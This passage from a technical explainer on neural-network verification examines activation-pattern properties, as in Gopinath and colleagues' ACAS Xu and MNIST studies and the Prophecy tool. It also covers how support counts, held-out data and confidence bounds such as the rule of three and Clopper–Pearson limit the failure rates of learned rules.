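For the input (1, −1), removing N21 and N22 leaves {N11 on, N12 off}, which still implies class 1. Removing the first layer as well leaves an empty pattern that every input follows, including those in class 2, so the first layer is critical. Without N11, the input (−2, 0) follows the pattern and both scores are 0. Without N12, the input (4, 3) follows it and gets class 2. Neither neuron can go, so the result is {N11 on, N12 off}. (The loop in the published pseudocode stops before the first layer, but the paper's own worked example includes it.)

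The result is always closed, because the method keeps every layer before the critical one. It is minimal among closed patterns but may not cover the largest region. Finding the pattern with the fewest neurons could require checking exponentially many candidates. The greedy method needs at most n + m solver calls for a network with n layers, including the output layer, and at most m neurons in each, which is 57 calls for an ACAS Xu network. The calls tend to get harder as the method removes neurons, because each removed neuron is one more ReLU that the solver may have to split on.

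### Learning patterns from many inputs

The second method uses data to avoid most solver calls. It trains a decision tree, which classifies inputs through a series of yes-or-no tests. Here, each test checks whether a certain neuron is on.

1. Run the network on every input in a dataset. For each input, record the states of the neurons in one layer and whether the output meets the postcondition.
2. Train a decision tree to predict the postcondition from the neuron states. Each path from the top of the tree to a leaf is an activation pattern.
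3. Discard every pattern with an exception, meaning an input in the dataset that follows the pattern but violates the postcondition.
4. Sort the remaining patterns by support, the number of inputs in the dataset that follow them.
5. Try to prove each pattern with one solver call, starting with the highest support.

When the postcondition is a predicted class, a single tree can predict the class directly and supply patterns for all classes at once.

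Gopinath and colleagues apply this to the first layer of the example network, using the five inputs from the table. Their tree tests N11 and then N12. Two inputs, (1, −1) and (0, −1), have N11 on and N12 off, and both get class 1, so {N11 on, N12 off} passes the filter. Two others, (1, 0) and (4, 3), have both neurons on but get different classes, so the method discards that pattern.

A tree that tested N12 first would produce a shorter pattern, {N12 off}. The same two inputs follow it without exception, but it does not imply y1 > y2, because the scores tie at (−2, 0). The data do not show this problem, so only the solver can find it.

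After a counterexample, the method strengthens the pattern. It first adds any other neurons in the layer that have the same state for all supporting inputs. In this case N11 is on for both inputs, so {N12 off} becomes {N11 on, N12 off}, which the solver can prove. If the stronger pattern also fails, the method fixes every neuron in the layer to its state for one supporting input. If that fails too, it discards the pattern. Another option is to add the counterexample to the dataset and train a new tree, but this may take many solver calls.

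The first kind of strengthening shrinks the region without changing the support. By construction, both inputs that follow {N12 off} also follow {N11 on, N12 off}, so we cannot use support counts to tell the false pattern from the true one.

### What the 2019 study proved

Gopinath and colleagues tested both kinds of property on one ACAS Xu network, using 384,221 inputs. Learning the trees took about 45 seconds per layer. The pattern with the highest support was for "clear of conflict" in the fifth of the six hidden layers. Its support was 109,417 inputs, or 28% of the dataset, according to the paper's text, though a table lists 109,147. The network's output was "clear of conflict" for all of these inputs.

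Even so, Reluplex could not prove the pattern as the tree had learned it. It proved a strengthened version after two rounds of refinement, within five minutes. In one proof that used this pattern, the strengthened version fixed 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. The paper doesn't give the stronger pattern's support, but since two neurons remained free, the refinement probably added only neurons whose state all the supporting inputs shared. If so, all 109,417 inputs still follow the stronger pattern.

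They also divided the layer property into input properties. They took 5,532 of the supporting inputs and recorded the state of every neuron up to the fifth layer, which gave 3,600 distinct patterns. Reluplex proved all of them, taking about a minute each on average. These patterns leave only the 50 neurons of the last hidden layer undecided. But each covers only about 1.5 of the 5,532 inputs on average, and together they cover about 5% of the inputs that follow the layer pattern.

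An input property in five dimensions is hard to read because it can contain several hundred inequalities. Gopinath and colleagues used linear programming to find a box entirely inside each region. Each inequality must hold at the least favourable end of each variable's range. For example, x1 − x2 > 0 holds throughout a box if the lowest x1 exceeds the highest x2, and x1 + x2 ≤ 0 holds if the two highest values add up to at most 0. The box with x1 between −0.5 and 1 and x2 between −2 and −1 meets both conditions, so it lies inside the region of {N11 on, N12 off}.

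One ACAS Xu box gives "clear of conflict" when the intruder is between 31,900 and 37,976 feet away, at an angle between 1.684 and 2.513 radians and a relative heading of −2.83, and flies at 300 feet per second while the drone flies at 414 to 507. Experts on the system confirmed that such rules were valid and new to them. The boxes are narrow. This one allows only one heading and one intruder speed, and the relative heading varies by no more than 0.01 radians in any of the 20 boxes listed in the paper's appendix. Some boxes came from high-support patterns that Reluplex failed to prove within 12 hours, so the evidence for them is the data and the experts' judgement.

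Another way to make a pattern readable is to start from one input that follows it and drop as many of the input's values as possible. After each drop, the solver checks whether the remaining values still force the pattern. For one "clear of conflict" pattern in the second layer, this showed that neither aircraft's speed matters when the distance is 48,608 feet, the angle is −3.14 and the relative heading is −2.83.

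The study's other proofs concerned a small MNIST network with ten layers of ten ReLUs. The greedy method produced 22 input properties for it. One for the digit 6 covered 3,904 training images, but half covered fewer than 20. One for the digit 9 fixed all 100 neurons and covered a single image. Layer properties had higher support. A pattern for the digit 0 listed only six neurons in the seventh layer and had a support of 5,333.

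For some MNIST patterns, Reluplex returned counterexamples instead of proofs. Each counterexample was an image that closely resembled a training image and followed the same pattern but received a different label. Such images are potential adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly so that the network misclassifies them), so a failed proof can be useful for testing.

### Counterexamples that no input produces

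A solver can check a layer property in two ways. It can model the whole network, so that the layer's values must come from some input, or it can ignore the earlier layers and allow any values that fit the pattern. The second way takes much less computation. For the fifth layer of an ACAS Xu network, it involves only the last 50 ReLUs instead of all 300.

If the second check finds no violation, the property holds, because the allowed values include everything that real inputs can produce. But a violation may be spurious. In the example network, {N21 on} implies class 1, because N21 and N22 are never on together. N21 is on only if 0.5·N11 > 0.2·N12, and N22 is on only if 0.1·N12 > 0.5·N11. Both would require 0.1·N12 > 0.2·N12, which is impossible because N12 is never negative. A solver that ignores the first layer lacks this constraint, so it can set N21 = 1 and N22 = 2, get y1 = −1 and reject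 a true property.

Gopinath and colleagues define layer properties over real inputs, but they describe the implementation only as a modification of Reluplex that constrains intermediate neuron values. The modified solver may have checked only the layer values that real inputs produce, or it may have checked others too. The attempts to prove the fifth-layer pattern may therefore have failed because of real aircraft encounters that the data missed, or because of layer values that no encounter produces. In the second case, the original pattern might have been true. The proof of the strengthened pattern is valid either way.

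### Splitting a proof at a layer

A layer property can also help prove a rule that people wrote. Let A be a condition on the inputs, B the required advisory and σ a layer pattern. If A implies σ and σ implies B, then A implies B. Proving that A implies σ involves only the network up to the layer of σ. The proof that σ implies B doesn't depend on A, so it can also help prove other rules with the same advisory.

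Gopinath and colleagues tried this on three rules that require "clear of conflict". For each rule, they chose the learned pattern that the most inputs in the rule's region followed. This was the same fifth-layer pattern for all three rules.

| Rule | Inputs in the region that follow the pattern | Direct proof | Split proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 195 of 195 | 31 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 2 | 5,276 of 7,618 | No result after 12 hours | Longest job 2 hours 10 minutes |
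| 3 | 256 of 441 | About 5 hours | Longest job 1 hour 30 minutes |

The proof of the first rule followed the scheme exactly. Reluplex took five minutes to prove that the strengthened pattern implies the advisory, and two minutes to prove that every input in the region follows the pattern. These times do not include learning the patterns.

The other two regions contain many inputs that do not follow the pattern, so A does not imply σ and the scheme does not apply directly. For these rules, the researchers recorded the neuron states up to the fifth layer for each input in the region that did follow the pattern. Each combination of states defined a small part of the region, and parallel solver runs proved the advisory for every part. This took an hour for the second rule and six minutes for the third.

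To cover the rest of the region, they then computed a box inside each part, divided the space outside the boxes into pieces and checked the pieces in parallel. This leaves no gaps, because any input outside all the parts is also outside all the boxes. The longest times in the table come from this stage.

In these two proofs, the layer pattern only determined how to divide the region and never served as an intermediate step. The times are for the slowest job, and the paper doesn't report the number of jobs or the total computing time. The results show that a user with enough processors gets an answer sooner, but not that the method requires less computation. Only the first rule gives a direct comparison of the work.

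### What Prophecy proves

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes the current version of the tool that grew out of this work. The tool, also called Prophecy, learns patterns with decision trees and can then call Marabou to prove them. Its rules can contain thresholds, such as "neuron 5 is above 2,202.6", as well as on/off states. For each class, Prophecy tries to prove the rule with the highest support. It sends Marabou a separate query for each rival class, and Marabou searches for an input that gives the rival a higher score.

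Prophecy gives Marabou a precondition built from the training inputs that follow the rule, instead of the rule itself. It records the lowest and highest value of each input variable and of each neuron in the layer across all of these inputs. These ranges form two boxes, one for the inputs and one for the layer values. The proof has up to three stages, and moves to the next one if Marabou finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

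| Stage | Inputs allowed | Layer values allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The range of the supporting inputs | The range of the supporting inputs |
| 2 | The range of the supporting inputs | The values for one supporting input |
| 3 | One supporting input | The values for that input |

Marabou models the whole network, so any counterexample it finds is a real input. Every supporting input meets the rule's conditions, so every point in the layer box does too, and the checked region lies inside the rule's region. Even a proof at the first stage does not cover inputs that follow the rule but fall outside either box.

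A false rule can pass this test. In the example network, the pattern {N11 on} is the false property "if x1 > x2, the network predicts class 1". A dataset might contain (1, −1), (0, −1) and (1, 0), which all follow the pattern and get class 1, but not (4, 3). The input box then has x1 between 0 and 1 and x2 between −1 and 0, and the layer box has N11 between 1 and 2 and N12 between 0 and 1. Inside these boxes, the sum entering N21 is at least 0.5·1 − 0.2·1 = 0.3 and N22 is off, so the network always predicts class 1. Marabou would confirm this at the first stage, although (4, 3), which lies outside the boxes, follows the pattern and gets class 2.

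The later stages add almost nothing. In a feed-forward network, the values of any one layer determine the output. Once the second stage fixes all the values of one layer, every allowed input gives the same output as the supporting input, which already had the right class. The third stage amounts to running the network on a single known input. Gopinath and colleagues point out that this stage always succeeds, so the procedure is guaranteed to end. The published pseudocode doesn't return the stage at which the proof succeeded, although users need it to tell what the proof covers.

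They demonstrate the tool on an MNIST network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. A rule for the digit 5, with a support of 4,332 training images, passed the first stage in 15 seconds. The rule uses the last layer, which has ten neurons, one for each digit, so the neurons' values are apparently the output scores. If so, the rule nearly restates its conclusion. It requires neuron 5 to be above 2,202.6 and eight of the other nine to be below 1,779, which already guarantees that 5 scores higher than those eight digits. The proof only has to show that 5 also scores higher than 9, for which the rule allows values up to 2,664.

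A rule for the digit 2 was harder to prove. It has a support of 917 and uses on/off states in the earlier fully connected layer, which has 32 neurons. At the first stage, Marabou proved that no input in the boxes gives any digit from 4 to 9 a higher score than 2. It timed out on the queries for 0, 1 and 3, so it remains unknown whether the network could classify an image in the boxes as one of those digits. The whole process took 20 minutes. A partial proof like this can be useful if some mistakes matter more than others.

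A proof also can't establish that a prediction is correct. Prophecy can learn rules for correct classification because the training images have labels, but the other images in the boxes have none, so the solver can prove that the network predicts a 5 but not that the image shows one. The same is true of a model that estimates the noise of an aerofoil. Prophecy learned rules for when the model's error is below 0.192, its average error on the training data. The true noise level is unknown for new inputs, so the property given to the solver only requires the output to stay within 0.192 of the range of outputs for the supporting inputs.

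### Patterns for a whole class

Other researchers have proved patterns without adding boxes. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) looked for one pattern per digit, across all layers, that most images of the digit share. The decision-tree method instead finds many patterns within one layer. Their method runs the network on every training image of the digit and lists each neuron that has the same state for at least 99% of those images.

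For an MNIST network with four layers of 256 neurons, Marabou proved that every possible image that follows the pattern for the digit 1 gets the label 1. Of the 1,135 test images of a 1, 959 (84%) follow the pattern. The neighbourhoods in ordinary robustness properties are far too small to cover so many test images. The 2021 verification competition allowed each pixel to change by at most 0.05, and even the two most similar images of the same digit differ by more than that in some pixel.

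The threshold of 99% determines how many inputs the pattern covers and whether the solver can prove it. With a threshold of 100%, the pattern lists fewer neurons, and 1,124 of the 1,135 test images follow it. But even with the inputs also restricted to within 0.2 of a single image, Marabou could rule out only two of the nine wrong digits. For the other seven, it found counterexamples or timed out.

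Geng and colleagues also checked whether the patterns of different digits overlap. If an image followed the patterns for both 1 and 7, at least one of those patterns would not guarantee its label. Some pairs cannot overlap because one pattern requires a neuron to be on and the other requires it to be off. The researchers used Marabou to check the rest. At 99%, no input can follow two patterns, but at 100%, they constructed an input for every pair that follows both patterns.

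The results were weaker for CIFAR-10 photographs. Geng and colleagues combined patterns with neighbourhoods of an image for a convolutional network with 2,568 ReLUs, and tested only one wrong class per image. They verified three of seven images with a threshold of 90% and changes of up to 0.12 per pixel.

A pattern can contain neurons that the proof doesn't need. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the 99% pattern and removes neurons as long as Marabou can still prove the property. Like the 2019 greedy method, this weakens the precondition step by step, but it starts from a pattern for a whole class and can remove neurons from any layer. The simplest version tries removing each neuron in turn. A second version removes random groups of neurons at once. A third uses adversarial attacks to find misclassified images, keeps the neurons whose states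 differ from the pattern on those images, and calls the solver only at the end. The table shows the results for the digit 0.

| Method | Neurons in the pattern | Solver calls | Test images covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 99% pattern | 751 | 1 | 71.5% |
| One neuron at a time | 480 | 751 | 98.8% |
| Random groups | 532 | 33 | 93.0% |
| Adversarial examples | 618 | 15 | 81.3% |

Removing 271 neurons raised the coverage from 71.5% to 98.8%, and the proof still held. The pattern may not be minimal, because the method keeps a neuron if Marabou can't settle the query within five minutes. On a smaller network that classifies breast tumours, the pattern for one of the two classes shrank from 102 neurons to 31, and its coverage of the test data rose from 81% to 95%.

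Geng and colleagues compared the coverage of boxes and activation patterns in a head-on encounter in ACAS Xu. They took three points at which the network advises "weak left" and computed the largest box around each that contains no other advisory. Together the boxes covered about 4% of the "weak left" region. A pattern learned from the same three points covered about 11%, and one learned from the whole region covered 26%. Removing neurons raised this to 32%, which still leaves about two thirds of the region without a guarantee.

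These proofs also concern the network's prediction, not the true label. In the 2022 study, three test images of other digits followed the 99% pattern for the digit 4. If a solver proves that the network predicts 4 for every input that follows this pattern, it also proves that the network misclassifies those three images.

Activation patterns have since become test cases for verifiers. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses a set of them to compare ways of choosing the next split in Marabou, and describes the regions as broad and numerically challenging. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a similar idea to circuits, which are parts of a network that reproduce some of its behaviour. Its algorithms remove components as long as a verifier can guarantee that the circuit remains faithful to the full network.

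Network size remains the main limit on proof. In the 2024 study, Geng and colleagues found patterns in VGG-19, an image classifier whose fully connected layers contain 8,192 neurons. They could not verify these patterns with existing tools, so they tested them with adversarial attacks instead. On average across the five classes they examined, about 40% of the training images followed the pattern of their class. For each of these images that the network had classified correctly, they made 100 misclassified variants, and none of the variants followed the pattern. Rules can be learned at a larger scale still. Prophecy took 81 seconds to extract rules from 263,168 neuron values in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, but its developers report no proofs for those rules.

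## Support counts and what they say about failure rates

If a solver can't settle whether a pattern guarantees an output, the remaining evidence is how the network treats known inputs that follow the pattern. The support count measures the amount of this evidence. In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues defined support itself as the probability that an input drawn from a given distribution follows the pattern. The distribution is usually unknown, so the share of a dataset that follows the pattern serves as an estimate. For the ACAS Xu pattern with 109,417 supporting inputs, the estimate is 28%.

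### Support, precision and recall

Support depends only on the precondition, while precision and recall also depend on the postcondition. Precision is the share of the inputs following a pattern that also meet the postcondition, and the failure rate is one minus the precision. Recall is the share of the inputs meeting the postcondition that also follow the pattern.

The four-neuron example network is small enough to calculate all of these exactly. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, so inputs fill a square of area 4. The pattern {N11 on}, which does not guarantee class 1, applies to half the square, so its support is 1/2. If ties count as failures, the pattern fails in the wedge where 3/7·x1 ≤ x2 < x1. The wedge's area is 2/7 and the half-square's is 2, so the failure rate is 1/7. One counterexample is (1, 0.9), where y1 is −0.14 and the network predicts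 class 2.

| Pattern | Support | Precision | Failure rate | Recall for class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {N11 on} | 1/2 | 6/7 | 1/7 | 1 |
| {N11 on, N12 off} | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 7/12 |

A solver can prove the pattern in the second row, but that pattern has half the support of the false one. It also has lower recall, because every input in class 1 turns N11 on and only some of them turn N12 off. Ranking the two patterns by support or recall would put the false one first. A large dataset would contain exceptions that show it is false, but a small one might not.

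Association-rule mining, which looks for regularities in records such as shopping baskets, uses similar measures. Suppose 200 of 1,000 baskets contain pasta, and 150 of those also contain tomato sauce. The rule "pasta implies sauce" has a confidence of 75%, which is the same as its precision. Its support is usually given as 15%, the share of baskets that contain both items. Under the 2019 definition for patterns, it would be 20%, the share that contain pasta. The two definitions agree for patterns without exceptions, the only kind Prophecy keeps. Data miners usually set separate minimums for support and confidence, because how often a combination occurs doesn't determine how reliable the rule is.

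*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) explains individual predictions with rules. One rule is that a model will call a review positive if it contains the words "not" and "bad". A rule's coverage, or support, is the probability that it applies to a random input. Its precision is the probability that the model makes the same prediction when the rule applies. Ribeiro and colleagues prefer the rule with the highest coverage among those with a precision of at least τ, which they set to 0.95.

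For networks that are too large for a proof, Gopinath and colleagues suggest the same kind of target:

E(P(F(X)) | σ(X)) ≥ τ

Here σ(X) means that the input X follows the pattern, and P(F(X)) is 1 if the output meets the postcondition and 0 if it doesn't. The expected value is therefore the precision, and the target limits the failure rate to 1 − τ. The pattern {N11 on} meets the target for τ = 0.85 but not for τ = 0.9. Even τ = 1 is weaker than a proof, because counterexamples can exist but have zero probability under the distribution.

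Support doesn't appear in this target, but it matters because precision has to be estimated from data, and higher support allows a more accurate estimate.

### Ranking, filtering and replacing proofs

How much an error in that estimate matters depends on how the support count is used. One use is to choose which patterns the solver checks first, starting with those with the highest support because they are expected to have the best chance of passing. A pattern that many inputs follow without exception is less likely to have common exceptions, but high support often also means a large region, which makes the query harder. A poor ordering wastes solver time but doesn't make a false property look true, because the solver must still prove a property before it is accepted.

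Support can also serve as a filter. Prophecy has an option to keep only the rule with the highest training recall for each class. For rules without exceptions, recall is support divided by the size of the class, so ranking a class's rules by recall is the same as ranking them by support. A filter is useful because a tree produces many patterns with almost no support. In the fifth layer of the ACAS Xu network, Gopinath and colleagues found 776 patterns for "weak left" with a combined support of 3,742, an average of fewer than five inputs each.

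Data is riskiest when it replaces proof. In 2019 Gopinath and colleagues tried this to speed up an MNIST network with eight hidden layers. They learned patterns at the first max-pooling layer. If an image followed one of the selected patterns, their program returned the pattern's digit and skipped the remaining layers. They selected the patterns by their precision on 5,000 validation images, without checking them with a solver, and then measured the whole system's accuracy on separate test images. With a threshold of 0.98, the system took 22% less time and its accuracy fell from 99.43% to 99.03%, or four more errors per 1,000 images.

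Five correct results out of five and 5,000 out of 5,000 both give a measured precision of 100%, so a threshold on precision cannot distinguish them. To account for the number of inputs, a user needs an upper bound on the failure rates that could plausibly have produced the results.

### The zero-failure bound

If a pattern has a failure rate of p, the probability that n independent random inputs that follow it all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The failure rate for {N11 on} is 1/7, so ten inputs all pass with probability (6/7)¹⁰, or 0.21, and twenty with probability 0.05. The network can therefore pass twenty tests and still be wrong on one in seven of the inputs that follow the pattern.

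The same formula gives an upper bound when p is unknown. Choose a small probability α and find the failure rate at which n successes in a row would have exactly that probability:

(1 − p)ⁿ = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n)

With α = 0.05, this is a 95% upper bound. If the true failure rate were any higher, the probability of n successes in a row would be below 5%. For large n the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

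The table applies the formula to the training support of five patterns, as if each count came from a fresh random sample.

| Inputs without a failure | Pattern with this training support | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | CLIP, image misclassified | 13.3% |
| 277 | CLIP, image correctly classified | 1.1% |
| 917 | MNIST, digit 2 | 0.33% |
| 4,332 | MNIST, digit 5 | 0.07% |
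| 109,417 | ACAS Xu, "clear of conflict" | 0.003% |

The bound falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of inputs but never reaches zero. It takes 299 inputs without a failure to show a failure rate below 1%, and 2,995 to show one below 0.1%. For the average "weak left" pattern, with about five supporting inputs, the bound is 45%.

If some inputs fail, the Clopper–Pearson method gives the corresponding limit. Suppose k of the n inputs fail. The upper limit is the failure rate p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of α:

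C(n, 0)·(1 − p)ⁿ + C(n, 1)·p·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ + … + C(n, k)·pᵏ·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = α

For k = 0, only the first term remains, and the equation becomes the one for the zero-failure bound. With 1,000 inputs, the 95% upper limit is 0.30% for no failures, 0.47% for one and 1.05% for five. If three of twenty inputs that follow {N11 on} failed, the limit would be 34%. The matching lower limit is the failure rate at which k or more failures have probability α.

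Both methods assume that the inputs are independent. Copying every input in a dataset would double the support of every pattern without adding any evidence. Ernst, Czeisler and colleagues (2000) describe a similar problem with Daikon in *Quickly Detecting Relevant Program Invariants*. Daikon runs ordinary programs and looks for invariants, which are properties that always hold at a certain point in the code. If a loop examines a variable many times without changing it, each pass adds another sample with the same value. This can make a coincidence look well supported, so they tested several rules for ignoring repeated values. Consecutive video frames, or several slightly altered copies of one image, can also inflate a pattern's support.

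### Patterns selected for having no failures

The zero-failure bound also requires that nobody chose the pattern by looking at the results. The decision-tree method breaks this condition, because it discards every pattern that has an exception in the dataset. The remaining patterns all have 100% training precision, whatever their true failure rates.

If a tree had 834 patterns, each with a support of 20 and a true failure rate of 1/7, about 38 of them would have no exception in the data by luck. The filter would keep only those 38. The zero-failure bound for each would be 13.9%, below the true rate of 14.3%. The bound would therefore be wrong for every pattern the user sees, even though it would be wrong for only about 5% of all the patterns.

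Daikon selects invariants the same way. It starts with a long list of possible invariants, checks them against the values from test runs and drops each candidate at its first exception. For tcas, a 136-line program, Ernst and colleagues report that this reduced 5,497,210 candidates to 23,687. Some of these could be coincidences, so Daikon estimates the probability that each one would hold by chance in random data. It reports an invariant only if this probability is below a limit the user sets. In tcas, this test removed 10,694 of the remaining candidates, or 45%.

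For example, suppose a variable is equally likely to be any whole number from −5 to 5. The probability that it is never 0 in ten samples is 39%, so the invariant "never zero" could easily be a coincidence. In 100 samples, the probability is less than one in 10,000.

A regularity can also come from the test data, and then a test for coincidence doesn't remove it. Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (2001), in *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution*, ran Daikon on a program that adds up the numbers in an array. They used 100 random arrays of 7 to 13 elements, each element between −100 and 100. Daikon correctly reported that the result equals the sum of the elements. It also reported that arrays have between 7 and 13 elements and that no element is below −100. The last two statements held in all 100 runs, but they described the test arrays rather than the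 program, and they disappeared when the researchers generated the arrays from a different distribution.

### Correcting for the choice

The simplest correction for selection divides α by m, the number of patterns to choose from. The zero-failure bound becomes 1 − (α/m)^(1/n), or roughly ln(m/α)/n. The probability that the bound is wrong for at least one of the m patterns is then at most α, so the guarantee holds however the user chooses among them.

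The tree for the fifth layer of the ACAS Xu network had 834 patterns for "clear of conflict". With m = 834 and α = 0.05, the bound is about 9.7/n instead of 3/n. For the pattern with 109,417 supporting inputs, the bound rises from 0.003% to 0.009%. The correction is mild because it grows with the logarithm of m.

However, this correction only works if the list of patterns was complete before anyone looked at the data. A decision tree uses the data to decide which neurons to test, so the 834 patterns were already selected using the data. A safe correction has to include every pattern the tree could have produced. Each of the layer's 50 neurons can be on, off or unlisted, which gives 3⁵⁰ patterns. The bound on the failure rate is then about 58/n when the support n is large. It is 0.05% for a support of 109,417, which is still informative if the inputs were independent, but 94% for a support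 of 20, which is too high to be useful.

### Held-out data

A better solution is to learn patterns from one set of inputs and test them on another. The held-out inputs were not used to choose the pattern, so the zero-failure bound and the Clopper–Pearson limits apply without correction. In both, n is the number of held-out inputs that follow the pattern, not the pattern's training support.

Dividing the data leaves fewer inputs for each purpose. For a later analysis of ACAS Xu, Gopinath and colleagues divided the 384,221 inputs into 288,165 for training and 96,056 for testing. If a pattern covered 28% of the test inputs too, about 27,000 of them would follow it. With no failures among these, the bound would be 0.011%, almost four times the 0.003% from the full dataset, but selection would no longer undermine it.

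Choosing the best of several patterns by their held-out results reintroduces the selection problem on a smaller scale. For ten patterns, one for each MNIST digit, the corrected bound is about 5.3/n. A user can therefore rank hundreds of patterns by training support and test only the top few on held-out data.

If a property's postcondition concerns only the network's prediction, checking a new input requires running the network but not labelling the input, so the supply of test inputs is unlimited. Ribeiro and colleagues use this to find anchors, building each rule one condition at a time. At each step, their method generates new inputs that satisfy the candidate rules and runs the model on them to compare the candidates. It takes more samples where the best candidates are hard to tell apart, and accepts a rule only when the lower confidence limit on its precision is above τ, so five correct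 predictions out of five would not be enough.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the resulting rules on three datasets, one each on income, repeat offending and loans, with three types of model for each dataset. Average precision on the test data ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, and two of the nine averages were below the 95% target. Average coverage ranged from 1.1% to 28.6%.

The usefulness of generated inputs depends on the distribution they come from. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the words in the rule and replace others with similar words. For images, they keep some parts of the picture and lay another picture over the rest. They call the resulting images "quite unrealistic". A rule with high precision on such images may be less precise on ordinary photographs.

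A postcondition about correct classification needs labels as well, so the number of labelled inputs limits the evidence.

### How Prophecy's rules performed on new data

In 2025, Gopinath and colleagues reported held-out results for several of Prophecy's rules, all of which had 100% training precision. Two of the rules predict that the model will misclassify the image, so for these a "failure" is an image the model classifies correctly.

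| Rule | Training support | Training recall | Test precision | Test recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, correctly classified 5 | 4,332 | 80.86% | 100% | 78.18% |
| MNIST, correctly classified 2 | 917 | 15.66% | 94.66% | 18.44% |
| MNIST, misclassified image | 54 | 50.29% | 80% | 30% |
| CLIP, correctly classified image | 277 | 92.33% | 66.99% | 69.00% |
| CLIP, misclassified image | 21 | 43.75% | 36.36% | 8.16% |

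Within each model, the rules with more support were more precise on new data. But five rules are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in other ways. The rule for the digit 5 nearly restates its own conclusion, so high precision is unsurprising. The CLIP rule with a support of 277 was less precise than the MNIST rule with a support of 54, so a given count doesn't indicate the same precision in different models.

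Even the perfect result for the digit 5 leaves some uncertainty. The standard MNIST test set contains 892 images of a 5. If Gopinath and colleagues used it, a recall of 78.18% means at most 697 test images followed the rule. The zero-failure bound is then at least 0.43%, about six times the 0.07% calculated from the training support.

The rule for the digit 2 failed on 5.34% of the test images that satisfied its precondition, 16 times the 0.33% bound from its training support. Some of these failures may be images of other digits that the network labelled 2. Such images would count as failures because the postcondition requires the prediction to be correct, but they would not be counterexamples to the claim that the network predicts a 2.

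### The CLIP rules

The CLIP results show most clearly how little a training count can mean. CLIP classified 5,173 images as showing a car or a truck, with 98.12% accuracy. To learn when it goes wrong, Gopinath and colleagues used 400 images that it classified correctly and 97 that it misclassified. They published percentages rather than counts, but the counts can be worked out. In training, 277 images were 92.33% of the correctly classified ones, so there were 300 of these, and 21 images were 43.75% of the misclassified ones, so there were 48. This leaves 100 correctly classified and 49 misclassified images for testing.

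The first CLIP rule has a test recall of 69.00%, which means that 69 of the 100 correctly classified images followed it. Combined with its precision of 66.99%, this means that 103 images followed it in total.

| Test images | Follow the rule | Do not follow it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 69 | 31 | 100 |
| Misclassified | 34 | 15 | 49 |
| Total | 103 | 46 | 149 |
| Share correctly classified | 67.0% | 67.4% | 67.1% |

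CLIP was right equally often whether or not an image followed the rule, so a rule that applied to every image would have had the same precision. Gopinath and colleagues write that the rules "show potential in capturing the logic that impacts VLM [vision-language model] behavior", but these counts don't support that claim for this rule.

The drop from 100% to 67% is partly because CLIP had misclassified more of the test images (33%) than of the training images (14%). Adjusted to the training set's share of misclassified images, the test results imply a failure rate of about 14% for the rule, which is still far above the 1.1% that its support of 277 would suggest.

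With the mix in the original 5,173 images, the same rule would have a precision of about 98%, but CLIP classifies 98% of those images correctly anyway. Precision therefore needs to be compared with the base rate, the share of all inputs that meet the postcondition. In association-rule mining, the ratio of precision to the base rate is called lift, and a lift of 1 means that the rule gives no information. The first CLIP rule has a lift of 1.00 on the test set. The MNIST rule for the digit 2 has a much higher lift, because only about a tenth of MNIST images show a 2.

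The rule for misclassified images was right for 4 of the 11 test images that matched it, or 36%, compared with a base rate of 33%. The two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for its precision runs from 11% to 69%, so the rule could be much better or much worse than guessing.

The tree had so many possible tests that it could separate the correctly classified training images from the misclassified ones, and so reach perfect training precision, even if the neurons contained no information about CLIP's errors. It had 348 training images and 263,168 neuron values for each. Sorting the images by one of these values leaves up to 347 places to put a threshold, so the tree could choose its first test from about 91 million possibilities.

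Gopinath and colleagues also learned separate rules for cars and trucks. On the test set, the rule for correctly classified cars was right for 26 of 44 images (59%), and the one for trucks was right for 27 of 46 (59%). Both did much better than the base rate of 34%, but a rule can do that just by separating cars from trucks, without detecting any errors. The test set contained 71 cars, and CLIP classified 50 of them correctly, so a rule that applied to every car and no trucks would have a precision of 70%. The equivalent rule for trucks would reach 64%.

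## Guarantees between a proof and a support count

Held-out data can bound a pattern's failure rate, but only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the data. Several methods give stronger guarantees without proving that a property holds for every input. They differ in which inputs they cover, how likely they are to be wrong and how large a network they can handle.

### Counting violations

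Quantitative verification measures how much of a region consists of counterexamples, whereas a solver's query only determines whether the region contains one. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) defines the violation rate as the fraction of inputs meeting the precondition that violate the postcondition. The paper rounds inputs to a grid so that there are finitely many to count. On a fine grid, the violation rate is close to the probability that an input drawn uniformly from the region is a counterexample.

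This separates networks that an ordinary verifier can't tell apart, because a single counterexample doesn't show whether a network breaks a rule on one input in 20 or one in a billion.

The class #P ("sharp P") contains the problems of counting the certificates for an instance of an NP problem. For 3-SAT, the certificates are satisfying assignments. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in #P. Such an algorithm would also make every NP problem solvable in polynomial time, because a count shows whether any certificates exist. Counting satisfying assignments is #P-complete even when every clause has only two literals, although a computer can find one such assignment in polynomial time if any exist.

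Counting violations is #P-hard because a 3-SAT formula can be turned into a query whose satisfying inputs are exactly the formula's satisfying assignments. The two-clause formula used earlier has six such assignments. Marzari and colleagues use this correspondence, which comes from the 2017 reduction by Katz and colleagues, to prove that their counting problem is #P-complete. Their proof therefore needs Sälzer and Lange's correction to that reduction.

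### Exact counts by splitting

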